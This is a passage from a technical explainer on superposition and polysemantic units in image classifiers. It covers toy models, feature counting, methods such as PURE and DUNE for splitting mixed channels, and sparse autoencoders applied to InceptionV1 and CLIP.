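With only feature 1 active, the false signals are gone, but the feature now reads 0.69 instead of 1. Longer directions can correct this: a length of 1.20 with a bias of −0.45 restores the reading to 1, although a half-active feature then reads only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks do combine longer directions with a slight negative bias.

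When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network's output is badly wrong. Each one's direction has a component of −0.81 along the other's, so they nearly cancel, and the bias removes what is left. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, so it appears in the output although it is absent from the input. If feature 1 were a car front and feature 3 a cat's face, the network would detect neither in a picture of a cat sitting on a car.

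Features 1 and 2 happen to come out right because each adds 0.31 to the other and the bias subtracts it. The cancellation is exact only when both are fully active. This arrangement fits another result from Elhage and colleagues, who found that when features often occur together and there isn't room to store them at right angles, training tends to place them side by side.

Sparsity makes the failures rare. If each of five features is active a tenth of the time, 80% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If all five are always active, no input has exactly one.

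Directions also overlap much less in a large layer than in two dimensions. Two random directions in a layer with 2,048 units typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. Such a layer has room for far more than 2,048 nearly perpendicular directions, but the small false signals between them can still add up. A hundred equally active features in random directions would produce a typical false signal of about 0.2 in the readout of another feature.

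Independent researchers, including teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replicated the basic results. That makes a programming error unlikely, but it doesn't show that image classifiers work the same way. The toy network has to rebuild every feature, while a classifier only has to get the class right. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure that the geometric shapes will.

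### Why cats and cars are cheap to combine

The loss from sharing a dimension is p²/3 only if the two features occur independently. If they never occur together, there is no loss. Cat faces and car fronts almost never occur together in a collection such as ImageNet, where most photographs have one main subject. But car windows and wheels appear together in most photographs of cars, so if they shared a dimension, the network would misread them nearly every time.

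Elhage and colleagues tested this by controlling which features appeared together in the artificial data. When the features in a set always appeared together, the network stored them nearly at right angles, even though its features as a whole were in superposition. When only one feature in a set could be active at a time, the network tended to store them in overlapping directions, especially opposite ones.

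Another reason for a classifier to combine distant things in one feature is that a false signal does little harm if it only raises the score of a class that was far behind. Norrenbrock and colleagues gave this reason for second meanings among distant classes. In the invented classifier, a false fur signal of 0.3 would raise the cat score of the car photograph by 0.6, and "automobile" would still have the highest score by a wide margin.

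This would explain why a single unit combines cat faces with car fronts. It also means the arrangement depends on the training images. A classifier for street scenes with several labels each would benefit less from storing cats and cars together.

### Other reasons for a mixed unit

Superposition makes mixed units unavoidable, since a layer with more features than units can't give each feature its own unit. But mixed units don't prove superposition. Suppose a cat with strength a and a car with strength b activate two units like this:

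unit 1 = 2a + b
unit 2 = a + 2b

Both units respond to cats and cars, but a linear readout can separate the two features perfectly, since 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 equals 3a and 2 × unit 2 − unit 1 equals 3b. The two features occupy two dimensions but are not aligned with the units. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features and how well a readout can recover them, rather than by what single units respond to.

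The ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages some alignment between features and units during training. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy network, many units stored a single feature, but more units stored several as sparsity increased. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often look interpretable, but less often than single units do, which suggests that features partly align with units.

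A second possibility is that some information isn't stored as directions. If a feature is a direction, doubling a layer's activations should make every feature twice as strong without changing what any of them means. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that scaling the activations of one InceptionV1 layer changed their meaning in later layers. However, this could happen even if every feature is a direction, because later layers have biases, so stronger activations can cross thresholds that weaker ones didn't.

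A network can also use a code in which only combinations of units have a meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the example of sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours. Four on-off units can represent all sixteen, with a different pattern for each. Each unit is then on for eight items that may have nothing in common. Elhage and colleagues count this as an extreme form of superposition, and it works only if the network never has to represent two items at once.

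Polysemanticity may also arise by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) argue that two features can happen to favour the same unit when training starts from random weights and then stay there, even if the layer has more than enough units for all the features. Shi and colleagues discuss this as "incidental polysemanticity". By a rough calculation, if 100 features each start on a random unit out of 1,000, about five pairs will share a unit, although at least 900 units have no feature.

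Toy experiments give this idea some indirect support. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer describe toy networks with enough units to avoid mixing entirely. They also developed a method of training and initialising the networks to make them monosemantic.

The capacity account by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) refines superposition instead of replacing it. It treats the dimensions of a layer as a limited budget, and features compete for shares according to how much they reduce the loss. Elhage and colleagues use a measure that makes the shares concrete:

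D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is the unit vector in the direction of feature i. A feature with its own dimension has a share of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has a share of 1/2. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5, so each feature has a share of 2/5, and the five shares add up to the two available dimensions. On this account, the most important features get their own units, and mixed units represent features of moderate importance.

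Dropout could also produce mixed units. It switches off random units at each training step, so a feature stored in one unit would often disappear. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue that training therefore spreads each feature over several units. Each unit then carries parts of several features, even if the layer has few features in total.

These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when researchers change the network:

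| Cause of the mixing | With a wider layer | After retraining from a new random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few dimensions | Many mixed units should separate | Mixed pairs should again be things that rarely share an image |
| Features not aligned with units | Mixing should remain | Mixtures should change freely |
| Chance at the start | Mixing should decrease but not disappear | Pairs should be random |
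| Dropout | Mixing should remain | Mixing should decrease if training omits dropout |

Several causes may lead the same unit to respond to unrelated things. The car circuit in InceptionV1 is consistent with the network having fewer dimensions than features, because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, but a single pair could be a coincidence. Comparing many mixed units across several retrained networks would be a much better test.

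### Counting the features in a layer

Some of these accounts differ in how many features a layer stores, which is hard to measure without knowing the true features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number with a sparse autoencoder. They add up how active each of its latents is over many inputs and calculate each latent's share p_i of the total. The number of "effective features" is then

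F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of units in the layer and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. They tested the measure on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five units. The autoencoder estimates correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights.

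They then applied it to small networks trained with dropout on three parity tasks, in which the network must determine whether the number of ones in a short list is odd or even. The count fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to half, although one might expect it to rise if dropout spreads each feature over more units.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a feature copied across several units takes up more of the layer, so fewer features fit and the network loses the less essential ones. The effect was stronger in narrow networks, which fits this explanation. Dropout could therefore make units more mixed while reducing superposition, so the number of mixed units would be a poor measure of how many features a layer stores. However, accuracy also fell, so some features may be missing because the networks learned the tasks less well. Bereska and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

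Another of their experiments supports the role of sparsity. They compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, tasks for which most features are probably needed on every input. The ratio rose to about 1 and stopped there. With further compression, the networks lost features and eventually failed.

They also used image classifiers to test an idea from Elhage and colleagues. As superposition formed in the toy networks, they had become more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors. This suggested that adversarial training, which includes such altered inputs in the training data, should reduce superposition. On simple images of digits or clothing, adversarial training increased the number of effective features by as much as 100% with two classes but reduced it by as much as 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower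 ones to lose them.

The measure is better for comparisons than for absolute counts, because the result depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder. It also gives little weight to rarely active features. Bereska and colleagues describe a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. If its layer had 100 units, the ratio would be 0.5, even though the ‌layer had ten times as many features as units.

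## Testing whether a unit is mixed, and splitting it

A unit that responds to very different images may still detect a single feature. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit whose top images include toy windmills and dogs. The unit seems to detect triangular shapes, which appear in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. So although digital clocks and cauliflowers have little in common, a response to both doesn't by itself show that channel 1660 in ResNet-50 is mixed.

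A unit's top images can also leave out its weaker responses, making a mixed unit look pure. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for labelling units automatically, compares random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images for each unit. The labels usually fit the top 0.1%, but the wider samples include quite different concepts. This alone doesn't prove that the units are mixed. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, each class makes up only 0.1% of the images, so even a perfect detector for one class would have images of other classes in its top 5%.

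The choice of dataset also affects what a unit appears to detect. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines a unit in a language model whose top sentences in one dataset suggested that it detected song titles. The same unit's top sentences in a second dataset had nothing to do with song titles.

Whether a unit is mixed also depends on what counts as one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that can be identified in different contexts, even if people find it hard to interpret.

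### Comparing how two classes activate a unit

Another approach is to compare which input channels activate the unit in each class. A convolutional channel adds up weighted signals from the channels in the previous layer. Much the same input channels should activate it in two classes if it detects one concept in both, and different ones if it detects two unrelated concepts.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) provide some support for this assumption in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They scored each kernel, the small filter that connects one channel to a channel in the next layer, by its importance to a chosen unit, then removed the low-scoring kernels without retraining the network. By scoring kernels on particular images, they could find separate subnetworks behind a polysemantic unit's different responses. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved a unit's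 activations better than choosing those with the largest weights.

Hesse and colleagues turned the assumption into a three-step test. They first look for channels that are relevant to at least two classes, meaning that each supplies more than 3% of the attribution to each class's score on more than 75% of that class's training images. An equal share among 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%, so the test considers only channels with an unusually large effect.

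The second step measures how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the candidate channel. For input channel i and class t, the average relevance is

r_i(t) = average over images of Σ_positions a_i · ∂A/∂a_i

Here a_i is the input channel's activation at one position, A is the candidate's activation summed over all positions, and ∂A/∂a_i is the gradient. Calculating this for every input channel gives one vector for each class.

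The last step compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ_i r_i(1) r_i(2) / (|r(1)| |r(2)|)

The similarity is 1 if both classes use the inputs in the same proportions and 0 if they use entirely different ones. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the similarity, so it doesn't matter if one class activates the channel more strongly. Hesse and colleagues call the channel polysemantic for the two classes if the similarity is below 0.5.

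Suppose an invented channel has five inputs with these average contributions:

| Input channel | Digital clock | Cauliflower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit strokes | 3 | 0 |
| Dark frame | 1 | 0 |
| White bumps | 0 | 3 |
| Leaf edges | 0 | 1 |
| Strong contrast | 2 | 2 |

Only strong contrast contributes in both classes, so the numerator is 2 × 2 = 4. Each vector has length √14, so the similarity is 4/14, or about 0.29, and the channel counts as polysemantic. A wheel channel might have contributions of 3, 2 and 1 from spokes, tyres and hubcaps on automobiles, and 2, 3 and 1 on trucks. Its similarity would be 13/14, or about 0.93.

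A general-purpose input can hide a mixture. If strong contrast contributed 4 instead of 2 in both classes, the similarity would rise to 16/26, or about 0.62, and the invented channel would pass as having one meaning, even though the clock and cauliflower inputs would be just as separate as before.

The real channel 1660 has a similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold, so the two classes still activate it in fairly similar ways. A threshold of 0.45 would have excluded this example.

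### How much depends on the threshold

Hesse and colleagues chose all three thresholds by hand. They checked the similarity threshold using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so two dog breeds are close together and a clock and a vegetable are far apart. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, they compared the classes' similarity in WordNet with the similarity of their relevance vectors. Almost all the pairs whose relevance vectors had a similarity below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet.

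The check suggests that the threshold rarely catches features shared by closely related classes, such as dog breeds. It can't settle the harder cases, because things with unrelated names can still share a visual concept. For example, a triangle detector could respond to both toy windmills and dogs and still represent a single concept. The check also doesn't estimate how many mixed channels have a similarity above 0.5.

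The test also needs class labels. A unit that responds to feathers and ink bottles only in pictures of quills would never become a candidate, because it matters to just one class. Hesse and colleagues expect their method to work better in later layers, where features are more closely related to the classes. They applied it only to the last convolutional layer.

### Splitting a channel without changing the output

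Hesse and colleagues replace each mixed channel they find with three new ones. The first keeps the inputs for concept 1, and the second keeps those for concept 2. Both also keep the inputs that don't clearly belong to either concept. The third, called the residual channel, has only these shared inputs.

An input belongs to concept 2 if

ρ · r_i(2) > r_i(1)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The rule for concept 1 is the same with the classes swapped. A smaller ρ requires a larger difference before an input belongs to one concept alone. In the invented channel, with ρ = 0.5, digit strokes and dark frame belong to the clock, white bumps and leaf edges belong to the cauliflower, and strong contrast is shared.

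The network then adds the first two channels and subtracts the residual, which is why the residual has a weight of −1. Without the subtraction, it would count the shared inputs twice:

(concept 1 + shared) + (concept 2 + shared) − shared = concept 1 + concept 2 + shared

For a clock with the contributions in the table, the clock channel gives 6, the cauliflower channel gives 2 and the residual gives 2. The total is 6 + 2 − 2 = 6, the same as before the split. For a cauliflower, it is 2 + 6 − 2 = 6. The total matches the original for any other image too, because the split only rearranges the original weights. If each new channel keeps the original bias, the biases also combine to give the original bias.

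The network has to sum the new channels before it applies the ReLU, so that later layers receive exactly the same activation as before the split and the classifier's predictions don't change. Applying the ReLU first would set negative values in the new channels to zero, which could change the sum.

On validation images of digital clocks, the first channel made from channel 1660 responded much like the original, while the second was mostly inactive. The reverse was true for cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate each new channel. The two concepts looked more separate than in the image for the original channel, but faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image. Hesse and colleagues suggest this may be because the two channels still share some inputs.

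They then split every channel in the layer that their test had identified as polysemantic. They did not report how many there were. On images of its own concept, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation, and the second averaged 125%. On images of the other concept, they averaged −9% and −21%. The residual was close to zero.

The paper's text and table assign the negative values to different channels. For any image, the first two channels minus the residual must add up to 100% of the original activation. With a residual near zero, the table's values total 105% and 104%, while the text's values total 93% and 116%. The table's totals are closer to 100%, so the table is more likely to be right. Both versions support the conclusion that each new channel responds mainly to one of the two classes.

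These averages leave out images on which the original channel supplied less than 3% of the attribution. The method chooses ρ to make the two channels respond as differently as possible on the training images, so good separation on new images shows that the split generalises, but it isn't independent evidence that the channel had two meanings. Hesse and colleagues didn't report the same split for channels with high similarity, such as a dog detector shared by two breeds. That comparison would have shown how much separation the procedure can produce from a channel with only one concept.

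Hesse and colleagues' method also handles only two concepts at a time. They suggest that repeating the split could separate more, but they didn't test this.

### Grouping images without class labels

PURE also examines a unit's inputs, but it compares individual images instead of class averages. Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the penultimate layer of three ResNets. For each image, they calculated how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the unit, again by multiplying activation by gradient. They then grouped the images by these contributions using k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to the nearest group average.

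Dreyer and colleagues call each group a "virtual" unit. To assign a new image to one, they calculate the same contributions and choose the group whose average is closest. One unit split into shaggy dogs and mazes, and another into printed letters and orcas. The method needs no class labels and leaves the original network unchanged. However, the new units exist only as groups of images and contributions, so researchers can't simply generate an image that activates one or switch one off, as they can with the channels that Hesse and colleagues create.

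To judge the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part relevant to the unit and compared the crops using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP places similar images close together, so a good split should give short distances within a group and long ones between groups. PURE did better than grouping images by the activations of the whole layer, and almost as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, a large vision model.

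The layer's activations work less well because they reflect everything in the picture. For example, one unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its top images also contain boats or aeroplanes. These objects change the layer's activations even if they have no effect on the unit. PURE uses only what contributes to the unit, so they have little effect on its results.

In ResNet-50, dividing the images into two groups made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that most units are fairly monosemantic. The estimate is rough because it uses only the top 100 images and no clear boundary separates large differences from small ones. Two groups may also be too few. One unit seemed to have three meanings, so dividing its images in two didn't help much.

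K-means always produces the requested number of groups, even for a unit with one meaning, so Dreyer and colleagues need the distances to tell whether a split is useful. But CLIP placed the dogs and windmills from the triangle unit in separate groups, even though the unit seems to detect the same shape in both. A method that correctly keeps them together would score worse by this standard. PURE also has trouble with images from one class, whose contributions can be so similar that they form their own group.

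### Splitting without labels or a residual

DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, combines the advantages of PURE and the method by Hesse and colleagues. It groups contributions without class labels, as PURE does, and creates real units that add up to the original unit, as the Hesse method does. The Bağcı and Hesse teams overlap.

DUNE uses a different grouping algorithm, which sets the number of groups automatically and can leave unclear cases ungrouped. If an input clearly belongs to one group, that group's new unit gets all of the input's weight. If it belongs to no particular group, the new units share its weight equally. In the invented channel, each new unit would get half of the strong-contrast input. A clock would then produce 5 in one unit and 1 in the other, which add up to the original 6 without a residual.

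Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the final layer of a DINOv2 model. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, as expected from an exact split. They also measured how well a single concept could predict a unit's activation across images, including images that activate it only weakly. The average correlation rose from 0.10 for the original units to 0.34 for the new ones. A correlation of 0.34 is still low, so many of the new units probably don't have one simple meaning either.

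The tests of DUNE included a control that Hesse and colleagues lacked, in which each unit's weights were divided at random. The resulting units were much less coherent than DUNE's, so the improvement didn't come just from having more units. This supports the idea that a unit's inputs contain information about its different meanings.

In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units, a far larger share than the few hundred out of 2,048 that stood out in ResNet-50. Both the networks and the methods differ. PURE uses 100 images per unit, while DUNE used the 400,000 strongest activations, roughly one in six, from a sample of two positions per training image. Weaker activations can reveal meanings that the top images miss, but they may also lead to more splits. Neither number is a reliable count of the polysemantic units in a network.

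### When one concept has two sets of inputs

All three methods assume that different inputs mean different concepts. The dog-head unit described in *Zoom In* is a counterexample because it combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads.

Suppose the left-facing detector contributes 4 to the unit for one image, the right-facing detector contributes 4 for another, and fur contributes 1 for both. The cosine similarity between the two images' contributions is 1/17, or about 0.06, far below the level at which a unit counts as polysemantic, so PURE or DUNE could separate the heads into two units. The split may help in studying how the network detects each view, but it would be wrong to conclude that the original unit responds to unrelated things.

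Class averages help in this case. If two breeds appear facing left and right equally often, both have average contributions of 2, 2 and 1, so their similarity is 1 and the method by Hesse and colleagues would correctly treat the dog head as one concept. The method could still fail if the classes tend to appear in different poses, for example if photographers usually show one animal from the side and another from the front.

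The opposite error is possible too. If a channel in the previous layer already responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, it can pass both signals to the next unit. The inputs then look similar even though the concepts are unrelated. Looking further back in the network could reveal the difference. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that future work could group images by the full circuit. But going further back would also reveal more differences between views of the same object.

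### Scoring a unit by the appearance of its images

The Polysemanticity Index avoids this problem by comparing image patches instead of inputs. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, took the 50 patches that most strongly activated each channel in two stages of ResNet-50. They used CLIP to represent the patches and divided them into between two and five groups. The index multiplies three scores:

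PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

S measures how clearly the groups separate. For each patch, let a be its average distance to the other patches in its group and b its average distance to the patches in the nearest other group. The patch's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and S is the average score over all patches, or 0 if that average is negative. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the patch scores 0.6.

Q measures how closely the groups match class labels. It is 1 if you can tell the class from the group and the group from the class, and 0 if the two are unrelated. D measures how easy it is to name each group. CLIP compares each group's average with 1,602 short descriptions, and D is the difference between the best and second-best match scores, averaged over the groups.

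Gupta and Kumar adjust each score by comparing it with values from randomised data. The adjusted scores, marked with hats in the formula, are 0.5 at chance level and approach 1 for scores far above it. The index multiplies the three adjusted scores, so it is high only when all three are high. A unit at chance on all three has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125.

The index distinguished real channels from randomised data very well. In the later stage, a randomly chosen real channel had a 98.7% probability of scoring higher than a randomised one. This shows that the top patches aren't random, but not that the index can tell a mixed unit from an unmixed one, because a detector for one concept also has an orderly set of patches.

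The individual scores don't establish this either. Wheel patches could split into a group of car wheels and a group of truck wheels, and Q would be high because the groups match the classes. D doesn't compare the groups with each other, so two groups could both match "dog" and still get a high score. The 1,602 descriptions consist of six wordings for each of 267 names, so a group's best and second-best matches may be two wordings of the same name. The difference between them would then be small even for a group that is easy to name.

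The calibration of S has a more basic problem. Gupta and Kumar describe creating the randomised data by rotating all of a unit's patch representations together. This preserves every distance between them, so S should change only through small variations in the grouping algorithm, and the adjusted score should be about 0.5 for every unit. The procedure as described therefore can't explain their report that this score alone perfectly separated real and randomised channels in the later stage.

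The rankings were also unstable. Ranking the same units with 40 patches and with 50 gave two rankings with a correlation of only 0.42. When Gupta and Kumar replaced the part of CLIP that processes text, the correlation between the old and new D scores was about 0.21. Their finding that later layers are more polysemantic therefore needs independent confirmation. Later features are often closer to whole objects, which could raise Q and D even if mixing doesn't increase.

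Gupta and Kumar also edited images to see how ten high-scoring channels would respond. In each image, they replaced the patch that most strongly activated a channel with another patch from the same group. This raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the channel's usual range. A patch chosen for an unrelated channel lowered the activation, and putting the matching patch elsewhere in the image made almost no difference at the original position.

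A patch from the channel's other group also lowered the activation. Gupta and Kumar interpret this as evidence that the channel responds to a particular kind of patch, but the result fits poorly with the claim that the channel detects both kinds. Patches from the other group are among the 50 that activate the channel most strongly, so a patch from that group should have kept the activation high. The new surroundings may have weakened its effect, for example if the channel also responds to the background.

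## What sparse autoencoders separate and what stays shared

The splitting methods start from a single mixed unit, but a network can also store a feature as a faint pattern across many units, none of which looks related to it. To find such features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a whole layer, leaving the original network unchanged. The SAE learns many directions, one for each latent, and rebuilds any set of activations from a few of them.

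### How the training works

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a simple and common design. For a layer's activations x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which gives the activation f_k of each latent k. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's activation by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. The b terms are biases. Training minimises

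L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_k f_k

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total activation of the latents, with strength λ. The directions need a fixed length, or the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Stevens and colleagues trained 24,576 latents for a layer with 768 units.

Suppose a layer has three units and stores a wheel feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a fur feature in the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). Unit 1 is polysemantic because it responds equally to both. A photograph of a cat, with fur at strength 1, gives the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.6. If each SAE latent matched one unit, the SAE would need two latents to reconstruct these activations, with a total activation of 1.4. A single latent in the fur direction would need an activation of only 1. Both solutions reconstruct the activations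 exactly, but the fur latent has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

Two latents are enough here, fewer than the layer has units, so sparsity alone separates the features. The autoencoder needs more latents than units when the layer stores more features than it has units.

Even then, an SAE can't always undo superposition. In the pentagon that stores five features in two dimensions, features 1 and 3 at full strength produce exactly the same activations as feature 2 at strength 0.62. The penalty is lower for a single latent, so the SAE would represent an image containing features 1 and 3 as a weak case of feature 2.

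The penalty also makes latents too weak. If one latent with activation f has to rebuild a feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent reaches only 0.9. The TopK variant avoids the penalty by keeping the K most active latents and setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed it for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* because balancing reconstruction against sparsity is hard and some latents never become active. Another variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit across a batch of images, so a complicated image can use more latents than a plain one.

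### Curves and boundaries in InceptionV1

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) then applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many latents as units.

One unit in these layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three latents: one for each curve, and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent became weaker and the single-curve latents became stronger. This makes sense, because a curve adds more to the penalty when it activates both its own latent and the double-curve latent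 than when it activates only one. A latent can therefore look mixed because of a training setting, even if the network stores the two curves separately.

Another unit responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE separated a general boundary detector from one specific to fur. It also found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and chose the examples by hand, so the paper gives no estimate of how often SAEs separate mixed units. Gorton also trained the SAEs for two of the layers on only part of each layer. InceptionV1 divides these layers into parallel branches, and Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. In a later SAE trained on a whole layer, even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with the curve detectors. An SAE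 trained on one branch can therefore miss parts of a feature.

### Scoring latents by the similarity of their images

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares units and latents on a larger scale, using CLIP and the ImageNet photographs. Its monosemanticity score is an average similarity between images, in which a pair counts for more if both images strongly activate the latent:

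MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

The sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. Here a_n is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of the two images according to DINOv2. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A latent active on one image in a hundred could then score at most about 0.0001, which doesn't fit the reported scores of up to 1.00.)

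In CLIP's last layer, the original units had an average score of 0.0135. Latents averaged 0.16 in an SAE with as many latents as units, and 0.23 in one with four times as many. People also compared the top 16 images for pairs of units or latents and judged which set looked more focused on one thing. Their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was little better than chance when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other, but above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

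The comparison probably exaggerates how mixed the original units are. Nearly all of them have the same score, which would be surprising if some were much purer than others. The scores are probably so similar because these units are at least somewhat active on almost every image. Suppose a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten koala photographs and 0.5 on 990 other images. The koala pairs make up only about 0.04% of the total weight, so the unit scores about the same as a random collection of images, even though its top ten images all show koalas. A latent with the same top ten and an activation of zero elsewhere would get a high score. Being inactive elsewhere is useful in an edit, but it is not the same as having one meaning.

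The score is also lower for features that several classes share. Photographs of bicycles, tractors and buses look different as whole images, so a latent that detects only wheels would score lower than one that detects koalas. One experiment used a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals. This kind of SAE has nested groups of latents and trains the smallest group to rebuild the activations alone, so the first latents tend to be broad. The first three latents averaged 0.06, while the last and largest group averaged 0.24. The broad latents may score low because they cover many species, not because they mix meanings.

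Stevens and colleagues found a latent in CLIP that is harder to classify. It responds to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The images it responds to have little visible in common, so the latent is polysemantic by a purely visual definition. But CLIP learns from images with captions, so it could plausibly have learned "Brazil" as a single concept.

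### A clean wheel latent still affects every vehicle

Even if an SAE separates wheels from fur perfectly, the classifier still uses wheels for every class of vehicle. Suppose the three invented units feed directly into four class scores. Each latent then has its own column of weights, like any other direction:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Wheel latent | Fur latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
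| Automobile | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Truck | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Bus | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Cat | 1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

For a photograph of a cat, with fur at strength 1 and no wheels, "cat" has a margin of 2.2 over "bus". Setting unit 1, which mixes wheels with fur, to zero reduces this margin to 1.8, so an edit meant for vehicles also makes cats harder to recognise. Setting the SAE's wheel latent to zero avoids this side effect. The latent is already inactive for this photograph, so the margin stays at 2.2.

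Suppressing the wheel latent still has side effects on other vehicles. If the classifier mistakes some images for automobiles because of their wheels, suppressing this latent lowers the automobile score by up to 2.0, but it also lowers the truck score by up to 1.6 and the bus score by up to 1.9, including on photographs of real trucks and buses. A purer wheel latent wouldn't prevent this, because trucks and buses have wheels too. The tower feature that SALVE's linear autoencoder found in both churches and petrol pumps may be a real example of the same problem.

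Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, measure how many classes a latent serves by its label entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of the latent's activation that comes from class c, among the images that activate it most. A latent active on only one class has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, a wheel latent equally active on four classes has an entropy of 1.39, while a latent equally active on digital clocks and cauliflowers has 0.69, so the mixed latent looks purer than the wheel latent. Lim and colleagues also calculate the spread of the class numbers, because ImageNet numbers related classes close together. A latent for many dog breeds has a high entropy but a small spread. However, a latent for the colour blue has a large spread, and so would the latent for clocks and cauliflowers.

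One SAE with 49,152 latents works on each patch of an image in CLIP. Removing the latents most often active for a given class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random latents had little effect until the number became large. Removing the latents most common across the whole dataset also had little effect, as one would expect of features that nearly every class shares. These results are overall accuracies, so they don't show how removing one class's latents affects another class.

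The same latents can also serve classes differently after further training. CLIP turns each class name into a vector and chooses the class whose vector best matches the image. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, a method that adds trained inputs to the image and text parts and leaves the original weights alone. They counted how many of each class's most active latents stayed highly active, dropped out or became newly active:

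| Task | Stayed | Dropped out | Newly active | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flower species | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

For flowers, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points, although almost the same latents were active. Lim and colleagues conclude that the training mainly changed which classes these latents counted towards. Satellite images were the clearest exception. The SAE was trained on the original CLIP, so it could have missed a feature that only the adapted network had. A check on ImageNet with an SAE trained on the adapted network gave consistent results.

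The table covers the half of the classes that MaPLe trained on. On the other half of the satellite classes, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 55.8%. A change that helps some classes can therefore harm others, even when it leaves the network's weights and most of the active latents unchanged.

*ClasSAE* (2026) builds class labels into the SAE. During training, it learns a matrix of how strongly each latent belongs to each class. To remove a class, it deletes only the latents exclusive to that class and keeps the shared ones. This protects other classes, but it can't correct a classifier that relies too much on wheels, because the wheel latent is shared and therefore kept.

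### Separating the edit from the reconstruction error

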